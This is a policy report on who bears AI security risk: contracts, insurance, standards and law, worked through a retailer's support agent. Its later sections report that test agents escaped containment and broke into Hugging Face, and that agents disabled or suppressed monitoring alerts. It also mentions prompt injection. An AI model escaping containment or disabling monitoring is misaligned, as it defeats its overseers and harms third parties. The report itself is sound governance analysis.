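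Scholars haven't settled which party can generally prevent harm at the lowest cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a growing consensus, with a range of caveats, that it is the developer for risks from the most advanced models. *Delegation Rights* (2026) instead divides responsibility by type of failure. Under its scheme, an agent's provider is responsible for actions outside the agent's authority and for missing logs, the platform for careless login security, and the account holder for giving fraudulent instructions or knowingly overriding warnings. This doesn't cover ordinary carelessness by the account holder. For example, a retailer might give its agent a key to every customer record without committing fraud or ever seeing a warning.

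### What the providers' contracts say

CoSAI's matrix can make a developer accountable for a model's weakness to prompt injection, but the developer's contract may leave most of the cost with the customer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* include these rules for businesses:

- Anthropic supplies its services "as is". Customers must judge whether the model's output suits their purpose and when a person should review it.
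- Each side's liability is limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits and lost data.
- Anthropic gives customers an indemnity, a promise to cover legal claims by others, but only for claims about intellectual property such as copyright.
- Customers must indemnify Anthropic against claims related to the data they supply, or to use by them or their users that breaks Anthropic's usage policy. The 12-month limit doesn't apply to indemnities.
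- Anthropic can suspend the service during an attack on it, and isn't liable for the customer's resulting losses.

Suppose the retailer's platform provider has similar terms and charges £18,000 a year. If an attacker copied all 200,000 customer records and this cost the retailer £400,000, the retailer could recover at most 4.5% of its loss. It might recover nothing, because it would first have to show that the provider had broken one of its few promises. If a shopper whose address leaked sued the provider, the retailer might have to pay for that claim too, with no upper limit.

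The shopper has no contract with the platform provider or the developer. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out, a contract can divide losses between a deployer and a provider but doesn't settle what happens to the person harmed.

OpenAI's terms also leave much of the risk with customers. Customers must supervise agents in proportion to the possible consequences, and they connect outside apps at their own risk. OpenAI's indemnity for copyright and similar claims doesn't apply if the customer turned off a relevant safety feature, and test versions of its services have no indemnity. For retailers that send their product listings to OpenAI, the *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* cap OpenAI's total liability at $1,000.

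Providers have a fair case for capping their liability at a year's fees. A provider that charges £18,000 a year can't see what each customer connects to its model, and unlimited liability would raise prices for careful customers as well as careless ones. But a provider that risks only that much has little financial reason to prevent rare, expensive failures.

Anthropic and OpenAI both contributed to the 2023 guidelines, which ask providers to take responsibility for their customers' security. Their contracts don't strictly contradict this, because a company can do the security work without agreeing to pay for every failure. But because the contracts limit what the companies owe, the main penalty for doing the work badly is losing reputation and customers. A better contract would keep the general limit but set a higher one for failures that only the provider can prevent, such as a break-in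 to its own servers.

### Evidence and notice of changes

A customer that can't make a supplier pay for failures can at least ask for evidence that failures are unlikely. Under the 2023 guidelines, firms should examine an outside model provider's security before choosing it, and providers should disclose known limitations and supply good audit logs at no extra charge.

The retailer should ask for three kinds of evidence because each covers something different. An independent audit report can show whether the platform provider patched its servers and controlled its staff's access during the audit period. The developer's documentation should describe the model's known weaknesses and intended uses. Test results give the rate at which attackers fooled the model under particular conditions, which may not resemble the retailer's.

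None of this evidence guarantees future security. A supplier could pass an audit in March and stop patching in April. The contract should therefore require the supplier to provide a new report every year and to give prompt notice if it learns that an earlier result was wrong.

Notice of model changes needs its own clause. The 2023 guidelines recommend that providers treat major updates as new versions and let customers try them in advance. Anthropic promises 30 days' notice of changes to its terms and prices, but a firm that relies on a model also needs time to test a replacement. The retailer could ask for 90 days' notice before the provider withdraws a version. It should accept same-day notice of changes to filters, because the provider may need to block an attack immediately.

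### Which reports a vendor will accept

Many software companies run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Its scope defines which flaws qualify. A report outside the scope may get no response, even if the flaw is real.

*Cursor 0day*, by the security company Mindgard, describes a flaw in the AI coding tool Cursor. If someone opened a project on Windows that contained a malicious file called git.exe, Cursor ran the file without asking. Mindgard reported the flaw on 15 December 2025. After a failure in Cursor's reporting system, Mindgard submitted the report again through the bug bounty programme, which closed it as out of scope. When Mindgard objected, the programme's operator reopened the report and reproduced the flaw. Cursor still hadn't fixed it when Mindgard published the details in July 2026.

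This is Mindgard's account, but it would be hard to hold the customer responsible for the flaw. An ordinary program runs an untrusted file, and a developer would have no reason to expect that opening a project would run it.

Flaws in a model's behaviour are harder to classify. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an independent AI evaluator, treats a flaw as a security vulnerability if it is clearly undesirable, could soon lead to real harm, and has a specific and feasible fix. Transluce classes most other model problems as "behavioral flaws". By that test, it is a vulnerability if a look-up tool accepts another customer's number, but probably not if a model obeys a hidden instruction once in 500 attempts, because nobody has a specific fix for that.

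The distinction makes sense for Transluce, which uses it to decide how much warning to give a developer before publishing. If vendors used it to set the scope of their bug bounties, they could ignore most reports of prompt injection. The retailer should ask each supplier for a contact who accepts both kinds of report and replies within a fixed time.

### What insurers exclude and what they look for

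Insurance could cover losses that suppliers won't pay for, but coverage of AI losses has become less certain. At the end of 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* found that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen so far. By April 2026, insurers in Australia were moving to exclude such losses, according to Insurance News' *Silent alarm* (2026). In November, Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies in the US, and that most policyholders hadn't checked theirs.

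Most insurers haven't taken a clear position on covering AI losses. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND studied the policy documents that insurers file with American regulators. They found some insurers that exclude AI losses and many more whose policies don't mention them, according to *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026). A policy that doesn't mention AI losses might still cover them, but the customer may not find out until it makes a claim.

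Exclusions can also be unclear, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new wording. Suppose a policy excludes losses "arising out of" AI, and attackers steal the retailer's cloud credentials through MLflow. The insurer could argue that MLflow is AI software. The retailer could reply that the flaw was a failure to check a web address properly, and that this has nothing to do with AI.

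The insurer AXA XL and the security consultancy S-RM described four AI losses that would each involve different policies: payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, faulty output that harms someone else, and an outage at an important AI provider. Hinton (2026) notes in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that they didn't specify which policy would pay for which loss. The wrong refunds in January don't fit any of the four well, because the faulty output cost the retailer money rather than harming someone else.

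AXA XL's Rebiah Bardot-Girard said AI worsens existing weaknesses in identity management, data governance, supplier oversight and incident readiness. The retailer should expect an insurer to ask about these areas, and could answer with its inventory, its table of accountable parties and the record of its last shutdown drill.

Some people in the industry doubt that the basics are enough. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, reports a claim that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. The claim comes from a podcast with Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to sell evidence about AI risk to insurers. The figure depends heavily on what counts as an incident, because standard cyber controls aren't meant to stop failures such as a chatbot giving false legal advice.

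Insurance gives firms a reason to improve if careful firms pay less. An insurer could, for example, charge less when each agent has its own identity and can read only the records it needs. A blanket exclusion also gives the retailer a reason to be careful, but leaves it with no insurance money to compensate customers. Insurers also have trouble setting a price while the law is unsettled. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous agents as an open legal question.

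### What a small deployer can still do

A customer that spends £18,000 a year is unlikely to persuade a large provider to rewrite its contract. A bank might negotiate a higher liability limit or its own audit, but the retailer will probably have to accept the standard terms or go elsewhere. It still has several options:

- **Compare providers before signing.** Published attack tests, fixed model versions and exportable logs differ between providers, even if their liability limits are similar.
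- **Keep the protections on offer.** The retailer should leave the provider's safety features on and keep customer data out of test versions.
- **Negotiate with smaller suppliers.** The ticketing vendor may value the retailer's business enough to promise notice before it changes a tool.
- **Ask the insurer specific questions.** The retailer could describe the MLflow theft, a leaked address and the wrong refunds, and ask for a written answer on whether the policy covers each one.
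- **Stay able to leave.** Anthropic's terms let customers cancel at any time. That helps only if the retailer can move to another model quickly, which its regression tests would make easier.
- **Join other small firms.** A trade association could ask for standard clauses on behalf of thousands of shops.

If all of this fails, the retailer can still reduce its possible loss by restricting the agent's access, which it can do without a supplier's or insurer's agreement. With a £400,000 breach, an £18,000 liability limit and no insurance, the retailer would have to pay at least £382,000 itself. Restricting access could keep the loss small enough for it to pay alone.

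## What governments do: standards, shared services and law

A retailer with an £18,000 contract can't make a large provider accept new terms, but a government can require the same terms of every provider. Governments have four jobs in AI security: setting baselines, checking whether organisations meet them, running services that no single firm would pay for, and enforcing the law. They have made the most progress on baselines. Little checking has taken place so far, and the first big attempts to hold AI developers to a legal duty of security began in autumn 2026.

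### Britain's code of practice

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. Its 13 principles follow an AI system from design to disposal:

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | Teach staff about AI threats; design for security; assess threats and manage risks; keep people responsible |
| Development | Track and protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test |
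| Deployment | Inform users and others affected |
| Maintenance | Supply security updates; monitor the system's behaviour |
| End of life | Dispose of data and models safely |

Most of the code's requirements extend ordinary cyber hygiene. An organisation that follows the code keeps an inventory, gives an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, logs what the system does and writes a recovery plan. Others are specific to AI. For example, a developer that trains a model on public web pages must record where it got them, so that it can later check whether a poisoned page was among them.

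The government divides the work among roles whose names differ from the usual ones:

| Role in the code | Usual term | In the retailer's case | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer or application developer | The company that trained the model; the retailer's engineers | Publish hashes of model components it releases to others |
| System Operator | Deployer, and sometimes platform provider | The retailer | Test the system before putting it to use |
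| Data Custodian | No single equivalent | The retailer for its tickets and customer records; the developer for its training data | Make sure the system's use suits the sensitivity of the data |
| End-user | Staff and consumers who use the system | Support staff and shoppers | Protect sensitive data |
| Affected entity | Others whom the system may affect | A neighbour whose address leaks | None |

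The retailer is a Developer, a System Operator and a Data Custodian. The platform provider has no role of its own but probably counts as a System Operator too, because the definition includes businesses that deploy AI for others under contract. Eleven of the 13 principles apply mainly to both Developers and System Operators, and only the one on documentation applies to Developers alone. The individual provisions are more precise, but the retailer would still need its own table to establish whether it or the platform provider keeps a particular log.

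In the code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A company can ignore both without penalty, but if it claims to follow the code, it has to meet the requirements. Several of the things the retailer most needs from the developer are only recommendations, including sharing test results, offering fixed versions of a model and keeping a record of changes to built-in prompts.

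The rule on unsolved threats is firmer. If a developer can't resolve a threat, it has to tell the System Operator, who has to tell the end-users. For prompt injection, the developer would warn the retailer, and the retailer would warn its shoppers. The retailer can then restrict the agent's access, but shoppers can do little except leave private details out of the chat.

In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the government's plan, and at least 83% supported each principle. But a company can endorse a principle without following it, so these figures are weak evidence of how many companies follow the code.

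### From the British code to a European standard

The government planned from the start to take the code to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI (2025) published a technical specification in April 2025 that divides the 13 principles into 72 provisions an organisation can track. In December it adopted a European Standard on the same subject, EN 304 223. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the British technology trade association techUK, describes the standard as building on the code and on the 2023 guidelines from NCSC and CISA.

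ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard, EN 304 223, and to withdraw any conflicting national standards. A French deployer and a German developer can therefore cite the same text in a contract. The retailer could ask its ticketing vendor to meet the standard instead of writing its own requirements.

The standard creates no legal duty by itself. ETSI lists the EU's AI Act only as a background reference, so a company that meets the standard can't assume it also complies with the act.

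### NIST's profile and overlays

The American equivalents are at an earlier stage. NIST is working on two sets of guidance: the Cyber AI Profile, which sets out the results an organisation should aim for, and the control overlays, which will specify the controls that produce them.

The profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cyber risk, to AI. NIST published the preliminary draft in December 2025, discussed it at a workshop in January and held three online working sessions in April and May. The public comment period has closed, and the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

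An overlay adapts NIST's large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to a particular use. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls with added guidance. For least privilege, the profile might tell the retailer to manage its agent's permissions. An overlay could be more specific and require each agent to have its own account, with access only to the records for its current task.

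NIST plans overlays for five uses:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as a chatbot
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts sales
- using a single agent
- using several agents together
- developing AI

The retailer's agent belongs under the third heading, but NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. The retailer would do better to use the CIS guides, which already cover agents and MCP, than to wait for NIST.

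An executive order of 29 September 2026 switched the US government to the term "Super Intelligence" (SI), and on 20 October NIST renamed the overlays project from COSAiS to COSIS to match. Existing documents keep their old titles, so the page for the Cyber SI Profile links to a draft called the Cyber AI Profile.

The change is awkward because the project's users had asked for stable language. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists a consistent vocabulary for AI and the stability of the profile over time among the main themes of the January workshop. A firm searching for guidance now has to try both names.

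### Who checks

A published baseline does not show whether a particular company meets it. Unlike Cyber Essentials, which has outside assessors, the British AI code relies mostly on companies checking themselves and each other. Developers and System Operators have to investigate an outside provider before working with it, but the code only recommends using independent security testers.

Customers waste effort when they each check the same provider's security. If 5,000 customers of one platform provider each spend 20 hours on this, they spend 100,000 hours in total, and most of them ask the same questions. One independent assessor could spend 400 hours on a far more thorough examination and give every customer the result.

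ETSI has published a document that gives such an assessor a method for checking conformity with EN 304 223, but someone still has to demand the assessment. A large bank can do so in a contract, but the retailer would benefit more if its government required a certificate from companies that sell AI services to the public sector. The provider would then need the certificate anyway and could show it to smaller customers at almost no extra cost.

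AISI's tests, such as Zero Energy, measure what models can do. They do not certify the companies that sell or use those models.

### Services that no single firm would pay for

Some security work is worth doing once for everybody. MITRE runs the CVE numbering system with US government funding, and defenders worldwide rely on it. The retailer would not pay for such a system alone, because it would get only a tiny share of the benefit and its competitors could use the system free.

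Reliance on one funder is a weakness. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract was about to lapse, and CISA extended it at the last moment. The EU's cyber security agency opened its own vulnerability database the following month. A second database is a sensible precaution, although defenders will have more trouble matching reports if the two become inconsistent.

Governments also help individual organisations find security problems. CISA scans the internet-facing systems of American public bodies and critical infrastructure operators for free on request. Britain's NCSC runs a free service called Early Warning, which alerts organisations to signs of trouble on their networks. If the retailer had signed up, it might have learned that its MLflow server was open to the internet. These services examine networks from outside, so they can't detect that an agent has access to too many customer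 records.

Free services can also disappear. The main American example is the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns state and local governments about attacks and helps them respond. CIS runs it, and federal funding let members join for free for years. In June 2025, it began moving to paid membership after that funding was cut. CISA ended its funding agreement with CIS that September.

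A centre funded by members' fees has a reason to provide what they want, and it can survive a change of government. But the towns with the least money for security are the most likely to leave, and they often need the warnings most. Their departure also harms the remaining members, because the centre learns about new attacks partly from the organisations that suffer them.

Small private firms have fewer such services. In March 2026, Liberal Democrat MPs proposed a clause in Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have required the government to set up a cyber support service for small and medium-sized businesses. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill 2024-26* lists the clause as "No Decision". The idea deserves another attempt, because one adviser who helped 200 small firms turn on automatic updates and second login factors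 would probably prevent more losses than another guide for small firms.

### What EU law requires

The EU has two main laws that affect the security of AI products, both adopted in 2024. The AI Act regulates AI models and systems, with stricter rules where the risk is higher. The Cyber Resilience Act regulates nearly all software and connected devices that companies sell in the EU.

| Law | Who has the duty | Main security duties | From when |
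|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Test models against attack, protect them from theft and tampering, report serious incidents | 2 August 2025; the European Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Make systems resist attacks such as data poisoning | Originally 2 August 2026 for most; now 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
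| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and devices | Report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The same manufacturers | Ship products with safe defaults, list their components, supply security updates | 11 December 2027 |

The dates for high-risk systems are later because EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them. Companies had complained, fairly, that the technical standards they needed were not ready. But the delay leaves people who deal with these systems without the act's protection for at least another 16 months.

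High-risk systems include those that sort job applications or decide who gets credit. The retailer's support agent is probably not one of them. If the retailer sold to EU customers, the act would require it to tell them they were talking to an AI system, but would add few security requirements. If it also used AI to choose among job applicants in the EU, it would have to keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee the system.

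Data protection law affects the support agent much more. In Britain and the EU, a firm must protect personal data with suitable security measures and usually report a leak to the regulator within 72 hours, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. These duties apply whether the data leaks through a chatbot or a lost laptop.

The Cyber Resilience Act legally requires manufacturers to provide safe defaults and security updates. It would apply to a ticketing program that the vendor sells for customers to install. It mostly doesn't cover services that run entirely on the vendor's own servers, which is how many firms now buy software, including AI. Volunteers who write open-source programs without selling them are also largely exempt.

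Attackers began exploiting the MLflow flaw on 17 August 2026, 25 days before the reporting duty took effect. If the duty had already applied, a company selling a product that contained MLflow would have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of attacks on that product.

### The Commission's powers and the reported inquiries

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million.

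The Commission may soon use these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both are among the companies that reported escaped agents. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers such tests. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think it therefore does not cover the incidents. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. An agent that escapes from a laboratory test fits neither description well, because the developer intended a closed experiment but the agent affected other people's systems. If the exemption applies, the EU could penalise a developer for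 poor security around a model on sale but would have no power over a more dangerous model still in testing.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August. At the end of September, he served a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

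The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) summarises the allegation that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

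The suit makes two kinds of claim. The first is that OpenAI is a "public nuisance", a legal term for someone who unreasonably interferes with rights the whole community shares, such as clean air or safe roads. This claim does not require a contract between OpenAI and the people at risk, so it is important for anyone left unprotected by the providers' standard terms. The second is that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive.

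A court may find the deception claim easier to judge, because it can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did. But if only that claim succeeds, companies might respond by promising less instead of protecting more. The nuisance claim would set a duty that a company couldn't avoid by making no promises, but the court would have to decide how much security is enough when nobody yet knows how to contain a very capable agent with certainty.

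Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The complaint also cites OpenAI's report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the detailed reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident.

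The reply is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it weakens OpenAI's position, because an escape was easier to foresee if every laboratory knew of the problem. Courts should also be careful with a company's own disclosures, because if honest reports become evidence against their authors, other developers will have a reason to publish less, and outsiders will learn less about how agents fail.

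The suit and the inquiries concern what a developer owes the public while it tests its models, so they would not settle who pays if the retailer's agent leaks an address. A clear ruling could still help the retailer, because a developer that has to isolate and monitor its agents properly is likely to get better at building controls for customers.

### Britain's unfinished bill

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend existing security law to more of the companies that other firms depend on. It covers certain digital services, data centre operators and managed service providers, which run IT systems for customers. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains how they would report a serious incident:

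1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, the company sends the regulator a short notice naming itself, the affected service and the incident.
2. Within 72 hours, it sends a fuller report.
3. After that report, it identifies the customers likely to have suffered harm, tells them the relevant details and keeps them informed.

The regulator and the NCSC would both receive the notices. The retailer is an ordinary shop, so it would probably have no duties under the bill, but it would benefit from its suppliers' duties.

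The timetable may be too slow for the retailer. If its platform provider discovered a break-in at 09:00 on Monday, the full report would not be due until 09:00 on Thursday, and the provider could wait until then to tell its customers. Attackers who had stolen the agent's keys could use them for those three days, and the best model in the Zero Energy test typically needed less than a day to take over a network. The retailer should therefore still ask for same-day notice in its contract.

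How much companies should report is also in dispute. The bill extends reporting to significant incidents that affect a system's security without disrupting the service. An amendment paper from the UK Parliament shows that Baroness Neville-Jones proposed leaving out data centre incidents that merely "could have had" a significant impact. A narrower definition would mean less paperwork for companies and fewer reports of little use to regulators. But regulators would also not hear about near-misses, which are often the least damaging way to learn about a weakness.

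Politicians have disagreed about AI throughout the UK cyber bill's passage. In February 2026, a minister resisted amendments on reporting AI risks, arguing that the bill is "technology-agnostic" and that naming one source of risk would give it undue priority (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*). By July, parliamentarians were complaining of an "AI-shaped hole" in the bill (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*).

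The minister had a point, since a stolen key does the same damage whether a person or an agent uses it. But a neutral reporting form may omit which model was involved, what tools it had and whether it acted without instructions, and the government needs those facts to spot patterns across companies. The government has since moved closer to its critics' position. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports an amendment of 19 October that would help officials learn how AI security incidents happen, with detailed rules to follow. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that ministers were also considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

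The bill is not yet law. The Commons considered changes from the House of Lords on 24 November, and the Lords are due to take it up again on 7 December. The security company NCC Group does not expect the new rules to be fully in force until 2028–29, because the government still has to consult on the details and give businesses time to adjust.

### The case for incentives

Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an American industry association, argues that governments should rely mainly on rewards. The reason is the familiar one that firms spend too little on security when others get much of the benefit. Clinton thinks it unreasonable to expect private companies to absorb attacks by foreign states at their own expense, and proposes several kinds of help for firms that meet a recognised standard:

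- **Procurement.** The government would buy AI only from suppliers that follow recognised security practices.
- **Legal protection.** Developers and deployers that meet approved standards for security and testing would get a "safe harbour", meaning a limit on what victims could claim from them.
- **Insurance.** Private insurers would cover ordinary losses, and the government would stand behind them if the failure of a widely used model harmed thousands of firms at once.
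- **Information sharing.** The law would protect companies that share details of attacks and weaknesses in models.
- **Money for small firms.** Grants and tax relief would go to those that lack the capital to catch up.

Clinton would also accept regulation, as long as governments remove duplicate requirements, weigh the costs of rules against their benefits and let rules that fail this test expire.

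Procurement is the most attractive of these ideas. A provider that improves its hosting software to win a government contract will usually run the same software for its other customers, so the retailer benefits without negotiating. Governments can also start without creating a new offence or regulator. However, procurement only affects companies that want public contracts, and small suppliers may find the paperwork too expensive.

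The safe harbour needs more care. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of a serious breach that would cost it £1 million in compensation and cost other people a further £1 million that they could never recover. Meeting an approved standard would cost the developer £80,000 a year and cut the chance to 4%.

| | Ordinary liability | Safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's yearly saving from meeting the standard | £60,000 | £100,000 |
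| Does the standard pay for itself at £80,000? | No | Yes |
| Saving from a further £10,000 measure that cuts the chance from 4% to 1% | £30,000 | Nothing |
| Does the further measure pay for itself? | Yes | No |

The standard is worth adopting for society as a whole because it prevents £120,000 of expected losses. The safe harbour makes it worthwhile for the developer to adopt it. But the developer then has no financial reason to do more, even when a cheap extra measure would prevent another £60,000 of losses. Victims of the remaining breaches would go without compensation. A partial limit on liability would avoid some of these problems, as would a standard that the government raises regularly.

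The choice of standard is therefore important. Clinton suggests NIST's AI risk guidance and rules for secure design, and recommends a handbook for company directors that the Alliance helped write. These are useful for managing risk, but they are too general to serve as the test for legal protection. A judge could more easily check whether a provider installed fixes for serious flaws within a set time, or whether each agent had its own identity.

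Clinton's cost-benefit test, if applied strictly, could similarly block a good rule because there is so little evidence on AI systems. Legislators could instead adopt a rule for three years, require companies to report incidents during that time, and then decide whether to keep it. The cost-benefit test should also apply to tax relief and legal protection, which cost the public money too.

### Voluntary codes and binding rules

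Critics in the British parliament want stronger duties. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee, which examines how well the country could withstand a crisis, published a report on 16 November 2026. According to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026), the committee thinks that the cyber bill would set useful baseline requirements but that "its scope is limited". It wants wider regulation and regulators with enough staff and money to enforce it.

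The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) also calls for legal duties on businesses that are essential to the country in an emergency. The committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) is the source of the much-quoted charge that the government "appears complacent", but the charge is about national emergencies in general, including shortages of food and antibiotics, so it is weak evidence about AI security.

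In a survey for NCC Group, 51% of the MPs surveyed said the UK was failing to keep up with cyber risks (Kelly, 2026, *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*). NCC Group sells security services, and MPs' opinions don't measure how secure British companies are.

Voluntary codes are faster to produce than laws. Britain published its AI code less than a year after consultation began, whereas Martin reports that the cyber bill has been in development for more than five years. A law requiring a particular defence against prompt injection could be obsolete before it took effect. However, Cyber Essentials, a voluntary scheme, still has few participants more than a decade after its launch, and careless firms are the least likely to join such schemes.

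A sensible division between law and guidance would depend on the duty. Legislators could require measures that change slowly and that only a supplier can take, such as safe defaults, prompt security updates and quick notice of a break-in. Regulators could cover the choice of filters and attack tests in guidance, which they can revise every few months. This would give the retailer most of what it can't negotiate for itself, without telling its engineers how to write the agent's instructions.

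### Governments as deployers

Governments also run their own AI systems, with the same duties as any other deployer. A tax office that puts a chatbot on its website is a System Operator under the British code, and a Data Custodian for the records the chatbot uses. Its failures can be worse than the retailer's, because taxpayers who distrust the chatbot can't switch to another tax office the way shoppers can switch to another store.

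Michael Brunton-Spall of Britain's Government Cyber Unit told the Lords committee that the public sector has "extremely low levels of resilience", as Martin reports. Most of the public sector is also outside the cyber bill. The government's response is a January 2026 cyber action plan with £210 million of funding. A minister told MPs that the plan would hold departments accountable for their own security, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*.

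A plan is easier to change than a law, and a department that misses its targets faces no fine. Fines would have limited value, since one part of government would be paying another with taxpayers' money. Publishing results would probably work better. Each department could report every year how many AI systems it runs, who can switch each one off and how quickly it fixes serious flaws, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Parliament could then question the slowest departments, and suppliers would have less reason to object when the government asked the same of them.
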